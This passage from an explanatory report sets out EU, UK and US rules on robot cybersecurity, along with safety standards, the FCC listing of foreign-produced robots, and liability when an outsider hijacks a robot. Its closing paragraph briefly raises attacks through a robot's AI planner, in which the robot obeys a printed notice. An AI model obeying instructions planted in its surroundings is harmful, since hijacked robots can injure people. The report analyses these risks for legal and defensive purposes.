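A hospital that privately reports a flaw depends on the maker to act on it, and until recently few laws set a deadline for the maker to respond. The European Union has started to set deadlines, but several of its rules for robots are not yet in force.

| Rules | Start date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK security rules for connected consumer products | 29 April 2024 | In force |
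| EU security rules for radio equipment | 1 August 2025 | In force |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, duty to report | 11 September 2026 | In force |
| EU Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Covers products put on the market after that date |
| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | The older Machinery Directive still applies |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, makers' other duties | 11 December 2027 | Not yet binding |

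### What the EU asks of a maker

The radio-equipment rules in Delegated Regulation 2022/30 cover most devices that can communicate over the internet. These devices must not harm the network, must protect any personal data they handle, and must guard against fraud if they can transfer money. The rules don't mention movement, so they address unauthorised control of a robot only indirectly, through the access controls that protect the network and the data. Makers usually show compliance by following the EN 18031 series of European standards. A maker that lets users go without a password can't rely on those standards alone and needs an independent body to assess the product.

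The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers nearly all products with software and a data connection, though not medical devices. Since September, a maker that becomes aware of an actively exploited flaw has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The maker must also tell affected users. These duties also cover robots it sold years ago.

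A flaw counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it without the owner's permission. An attack like the one on the Ecovacs vacuums could qualify if the evidence showed that the intruders had used the PIN flaw as well as stolen passwords. The discoveries by Azdoufal and tokay0 probably would not, because neither man was malicious. A maker that learns from a researcher that strangers could drive its robots may therefore have no duty under this rule to report the flaw.

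From December 2027, new products must also meet design requirements. Makers may not sell a product with a known exploitable flaw. They must protect each product from unauthorised access and prevent anyone from changing its commands, programs or settings without the user's permission. The Act treats the maker's servers as part of the product if the robot needs them for one of its functions, so a missing ownership check like DJI's or Shark's would count as a flaw in the product. Makers must provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

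The Act requires makers to fix flaws "without delay" but sets no deadline in days, so a regulator would have to argue that the 141 days SharkNinja took were too long. The design requirements also don't apply to robots that reach the market before December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies them later. A hospital that buys a fleet this winter should therefore write the requirements it cares about into the contract.

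The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) deals more directly with physical danger. Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The maker must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. Where the risks call for it, control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks by outsiders. After UniPwn, a maker would struggle to argue that an attack through a shared Bluetooth key was unforeseeable.

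The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in this software, and a log of those interventions and of new versions of safety software must be kept available for five years. These records would help an investigator who suspects that someone changed the speed limits, but they wouldn't show who sent robot 12 to an empty ward, because the regulation doesn't require a record of ordinary orders.

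The regulation allows a remote supervisor to start or move an autonomous mobile machine only if the supervisor can see the area, directly or through a camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. It is less clear how this applies to a fleet in which every delivery order sets a robot moving, since the nurse who places the order is hardly a supervisor in the ordinary sense. The regulation does not cover household appliances such as robot vacuums.

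### What falls to the operator

Most of these duties apply to manufacturers, but hospitals must also meet reporting deadlines after a robot is hacked. Under the EU's NIS2 Directive, which countries apply through national laws, larger healthcare providers must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. If an intruder has watched patients through a robot's camera, the hospital must also tell the data protection authority within 72 hours under data protection law, unless the patients are unlikely to be at risk. If the risk is high, it must tell the patients too.

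Suppose the hospital confirms at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an outsider has been driving robot 12 and watching through its camera. The hospital's early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and its 72-hour reports are due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it phones the maker at noon on Monday with convincing evidence of a new flaw, the maker's early warning is due by noon on Tuesday. Little will be known by then, so the rules require the details only later.

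An operator can also take on a maker's duties. Under the Machinery Regulation, a hospital counts as the manufacturer of a modified robot if it changes the software in a way the original maker hadn't planned and this creates a danger that requires new protective measures. The same rule could apply to anyone who uses an owner's signing key to install unofficial software.

### The UK's shorter list

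Under the UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its 2023 regulations, passwords on connected consumer products must be unique to each product or chosen by the user. The maker must also publish a way to report flaws and state how long it will supply security updates, though that period can be short. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

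The UK's rules cover robot vacuums but generally not delivery robots sold only to hospitals. The password rule doesn't apply to cryptographic keys, so the shared key that UniPwn exploited might have been lawful. The rules also wouldn't have required DJI to check which vacuum belonged to which customer.

### Standards for industrial robots

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 applies to the robot's maker, and Part 2 applies to the firm that installs it in a working cell. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity, but only where it affects safety. Makers and installers must assess whether an attacker could create a hazard, for example by changing a speed limit, and take measures if so. The standard also keeps an older principle called single point of control. While someone is steering a robot from a handheld panel, the robot must not accept movement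 commands from anywhere else. The Vision 60 isn't a factory arm, but its second-controller flaw violated the same principle.

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for securing whole industrial control systems. An operator divides its equipment into zones with similar security needs and controls the connections between them, called conduits. In the example fleet, the robots could form one zone, the fleet server another and the lifts a third. The maker's support tunnel would be a conduit that the hospital has to justify and monitor. Makers who follow the series also build security into their development process and handle reports of flaws.

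Each zone gets a target level according to the attacker it should withstand.

| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes a breach by accident or casually |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means and general skills |
| 3 | A deliberate attacker with sophisticated means and knowledge of industrial systems |
| 4 | The same, with extensive resources and strong motivation |

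Once UniPwn was published, an attacker at little more than level 2 could use it, while the original UniBLEed chain required one closer to level 3. A claim that a robot "complies with IEC 62443" means little unless the seller names the part of the series and the level, because one certificate may cover how the company writes software and another may cover which attacks the product can resist.

Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. ISO 10218 doesn't cover service robots such as the example fleet, so a hospital that wants its robots to follow the standard's principles has to ask for this.

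### What remains unsettled for two-legged robots

EU legal duties apply to humanoid robots even though the safety standard for them is still a committee draft. Until it is finished, each maker must decide for itself how to show that its robot stops safely, and makers may disagree about whether a controlled fall is acceptable. Buyers therefore can't compare safety claims for humanoids as easily as those for factory arms.

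Another open question is whether the Machinery Regulation requires an independent assessment of stopping programs produced by machine learning, like those tested on the G1. The regulation requires one for safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A program that keeps learning on the ward plainly fits this description. If a program's training ended before the sale, a maker could argue that it no longer evolves and needs no outside assessment. That reading would exempt many of the programs that most need independent testing.

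### The American list of foreign-produced robots

The United States has gone further than Europe in restricting robots by origin. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and communications equipment, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment judged to be a national security risk. It acted on a determination by a group of government agencies convened by the White House (FCC, 2026). According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the commission cannot change the list on its own and must carry out such determinations.

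The definition of an advanced robotic device covers robots that move over the ground, operate at a distance from a person and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any dock. They must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls functions such as navigation or remote command. According to the law firm K&L Gates' guide, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), this includes robot vacuums and lawnmowers as well as humanoids and four-legged robots. The definition excludes drones, road vehicles, regulated medical devices and fixed industrial arms, among other things. The Eiliko toy would fall outside it because it is too light, although strangers could rewrite the toy's behaviour over the internet.

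According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), another law firm's analysis, a robot avoids the "foreign-produced" label only if it is made in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its total component cost. Parts from allied countries count as foreign. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. K&L Gates gives 70% for that year, but Sidley cites the procurement regulation that sets the figure, so 75% is the safer number to plan with. A robot built in Ohio with $7,200 of American parts out of $10,000 would pass today but fail at 75%.

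Most electronic devices need an FCC authorisation before anyone may import or sell them in the United States. Equipment on the list can't get a new authorisation, but the listing doesn't cancel existing ones, so earlier models can stay on sale. A hospital, for example, can keep its robots and buy more of the same model if the FCC authorised it before 28 July. A model that wasn't authorised by then can't get an authorisation, even if finished units were already in a warehouse.

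A maker of a new foreign-produced model can ask the Department of War for a conditional approval. It must disclose its ownership and supply chain and submit a plan for moving production to the United States, including hiring, factory space and investment. Applications close on 1 January 2028. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026) reports that the first two robot makers approved were Husqvarna, from Sweden, on 9 September, and ANSCER Robotics, from India, nine days later. Their approvals have no end date but depend on the companies keeping to their production plans and on continued vetting.

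Five more robot makers, one of them South Korean, had joined them by late October, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). By 25 November, 71 companies had approvals across all the listed product types, including drones and routers, and Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) gives the average review time as 24 days. That is quick for a buyer waiting for a new model, but it leaves little time to examine a robot's software. Much of the department's assessment also concerns the production plan, so an approval doesn't show a hospital that a robot has passed a security test.

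More restrictions may follow. On 28 October, the President declared that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, which allows him to impose tariffs or quotas. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) explains that nothing has changed yet and that officials must report on negotiations with other countries by about 26 April 2027.

### How a security measure nearly blocked security updates

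Since December 2025, FCC rules have barred makers from modifying listed equipment under the usual simplified procedures, even if the FCC authorised the equipment before listing it. Those procedures cover many software changes. Without an exception, the listing would have stopped makers from sending security fixes to robots already in American homes and hospitals.

The FCC issued a waiver the same day. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers, including fixes for flaws, until at least 1 January 2029, but only for robots authorised before the listing. Drone owners had waited 30 days for their waiver after the FCC listed foreign drones on 22 December 2025. The drone and router waivers were due to expire in 2027, but the FCC extended them in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's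 *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* (2026).

If a hospital buys an authorised foreign robot this month, the FCC's current waiver allows the maker to send updates for just over two more years. The hospital could easily use the robot for longer than that, and Europe's Cyber Resilience Act will normally require five years of updates. The FCC may well extend the waiver again, but buyers can't count on it. The waiver also doesn't oblige the maker to write any updates.

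The waiver doesn't cover repairs that need new hardware, such as a protected chip for the robot's private key. According to The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), an authorised model must remain identical to the version the FCC approved, so a maker that wanted to add a better stop circuit could need special permission. The FCC gave the first such permission for robots to Intel on 22 October 2026, for one year and only for automated vehicles already working in its factories. The FCC kept the nature of the changes confidential, which makes it hard for others to judge whether they would get permission. It has proposed permanent rules that would allow more changes.

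### Does a robot's origin tell you who can control it?

In its determination, the government warns that hostile actors could use foreign robots to watch Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". This concern is strongest for software updates. A maker that controls the key used to sign a robot's updates can change everything the robot does, and a government may be able to force a company under its jurisdiction to use that power. The robot would accept the malicious update as genuine. Testing the robot before purchase can't rule this out, because the update may not exist yet. Keeping such robots out of the country addresses the danger, at least for new models.

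There is also an argument for acting early, since replacing a few thousand robots is easier than replacing a few million. *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the measure, points out that foreign telecoms equipment was deeply embedded in networks before the government moved against it. The foundation openly acknowledges that the measure also protects the home market for American manufacturers.

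The evidence in the determination mostly concerns ordinary security mistakes rather than deliberate access by manufacturers. K&L Gates lists three incidents cited in the determination: the DJI Romo flaw, UniPwn, and the hidden tunnel in Unitree's Go1. The Romo flaw and UniPwn came from mistakes that any outsider could exploit. Only the tunnel resembles deliberate access by a manufacturer, and its purpose remains unproven, as does the purpose of the G1's unannounced transmissions. The American-made Vision 60 let anyone on its network drive it without a login, so American manufacture evidently doesn't prevent security mistakes of this kind.

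The definition is also poorly suited to the concern about deliberate access. It is based on where a company builds the robot and what the parts cost, but whoever signs the updates and runs the servers can take over a fleet. Sidley notes that foreign design doesn't count against a robot under the definition. A robot assembled in Ohio from mostly American parts could stay off the list even if it ran foreign software and took its updates from abroad. One built in South Korea would be on the list despite having American software and servers. The Department of War asks about the origin of the design and software only when a maker applies for approval.

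Under a rule aimed at control, officials would check which company holds the signing keys, which country's courts can give it orders, and whether the owner can run the robot without the maker's servers. These things are harder to check than a list of parts. For example, a company can move its servers to Virginia and leave the engineers who maintain them where they were. That difficulty is the best argument for using origin as a rough substitute, but it doesn't justify treating a robot as secure because it passed an origin check.

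China's Commerce Ministry objects on different grounds. It called the measure discrimination against Chinese companies disguised as equal treatment and accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security, according to *China will take resolute countermeasures if US insists on robot, inverter bans* in Global Times, a state newspaper. The ministry demanded that the United States withdraw the listing and threatened countermeasures, as KSL's *China warns of retaliation if US sticks with robot ban* also reports.

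The FCC responds that the rule applies whatever the producer's nationality. That is true of the text, but in practice the rule falls most heavily on China, which has roughly 85% of the world market for humanoids according to CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026). Steptoe names seven robot makers as approved by late October, and none is described as Chinese. That fits the ministry's complaint, but nobody has published how many Chinese companies applied. Even if the ministry is right about the trade motive, that would not show that the security concern is false.

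### Who pays when an outsider injures someone

Suppose an intruder uses a known Bluetooth flaw to drive robot 12 into a patient, breaking her leg. In most countries this is a crime, and the intruder owes her compensation. She may never collect it, because investigators often can't identify the intruder, and one they do find may have no money. She will therefore seek compensation from the robot's maker and the hospital.

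The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives an injured person a strong position against the robot's maker if the robot reached the market after 9 December 2026 and her country has put the directive into national law. She must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the maker was careless. Courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product was defective. The maker owes her the same amount even if a criminal exploited the defect. It can also be liable for failing to supply a security update that the robot needed to be safe.

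The directive protects individuals, so the hospital would have to rely on its contract to recover the cost of a wrecked robot or a week without deliveries. If the robot had been sold a month earlier, the patient would depend on the 1985 rules, which leave it unclear whether software is a product.

The hospital may be liable if it was careless, for example by ignoring an available fix for six months or leaving the default password in place. If her losses are €80,000, she could claim the full amount from the maker, which could then ask a court to make the hospital contribute. Under a hypothetical 70:30 split, the maker would bear €56,000 and the hospital €24,000. National courts have little guidance on how to set the split.

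In the United States, a maker's liability for injuries caused by a hijacked robot depends mainly on state law. The maker will usually argue that the criminal's act, not its own mistake, caused the injury. That argument is weaker if the attack was foreseeable, so ignoring a published warning could badly damage the maker's defence.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency. It held that a break-in doesn't by itself prove that an organisation's security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove its measures were appropriate. It also held that a person's fear that someone will misuse their stolen data can count as damage. A patient filmed by a hijacked hospital robot could rely on that ruling in a claim against the hospital.

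No published judgment appears to deal with an outsider who injured someone by taking over a robot. Courts have therefore not settled how to divide liability between a maker that shipped a flaw and an operator that did not fix it, or how long a maker must supply updates before the risk passes to the owner. Attacks through an AI planner raise harder questions. A court might treat a robot that obeys a printed notice as defective, or decide that no maker could yet have prevented the attack. It is also unclear whether someone who only put up a notice where the robot would read it has broken into a computer.
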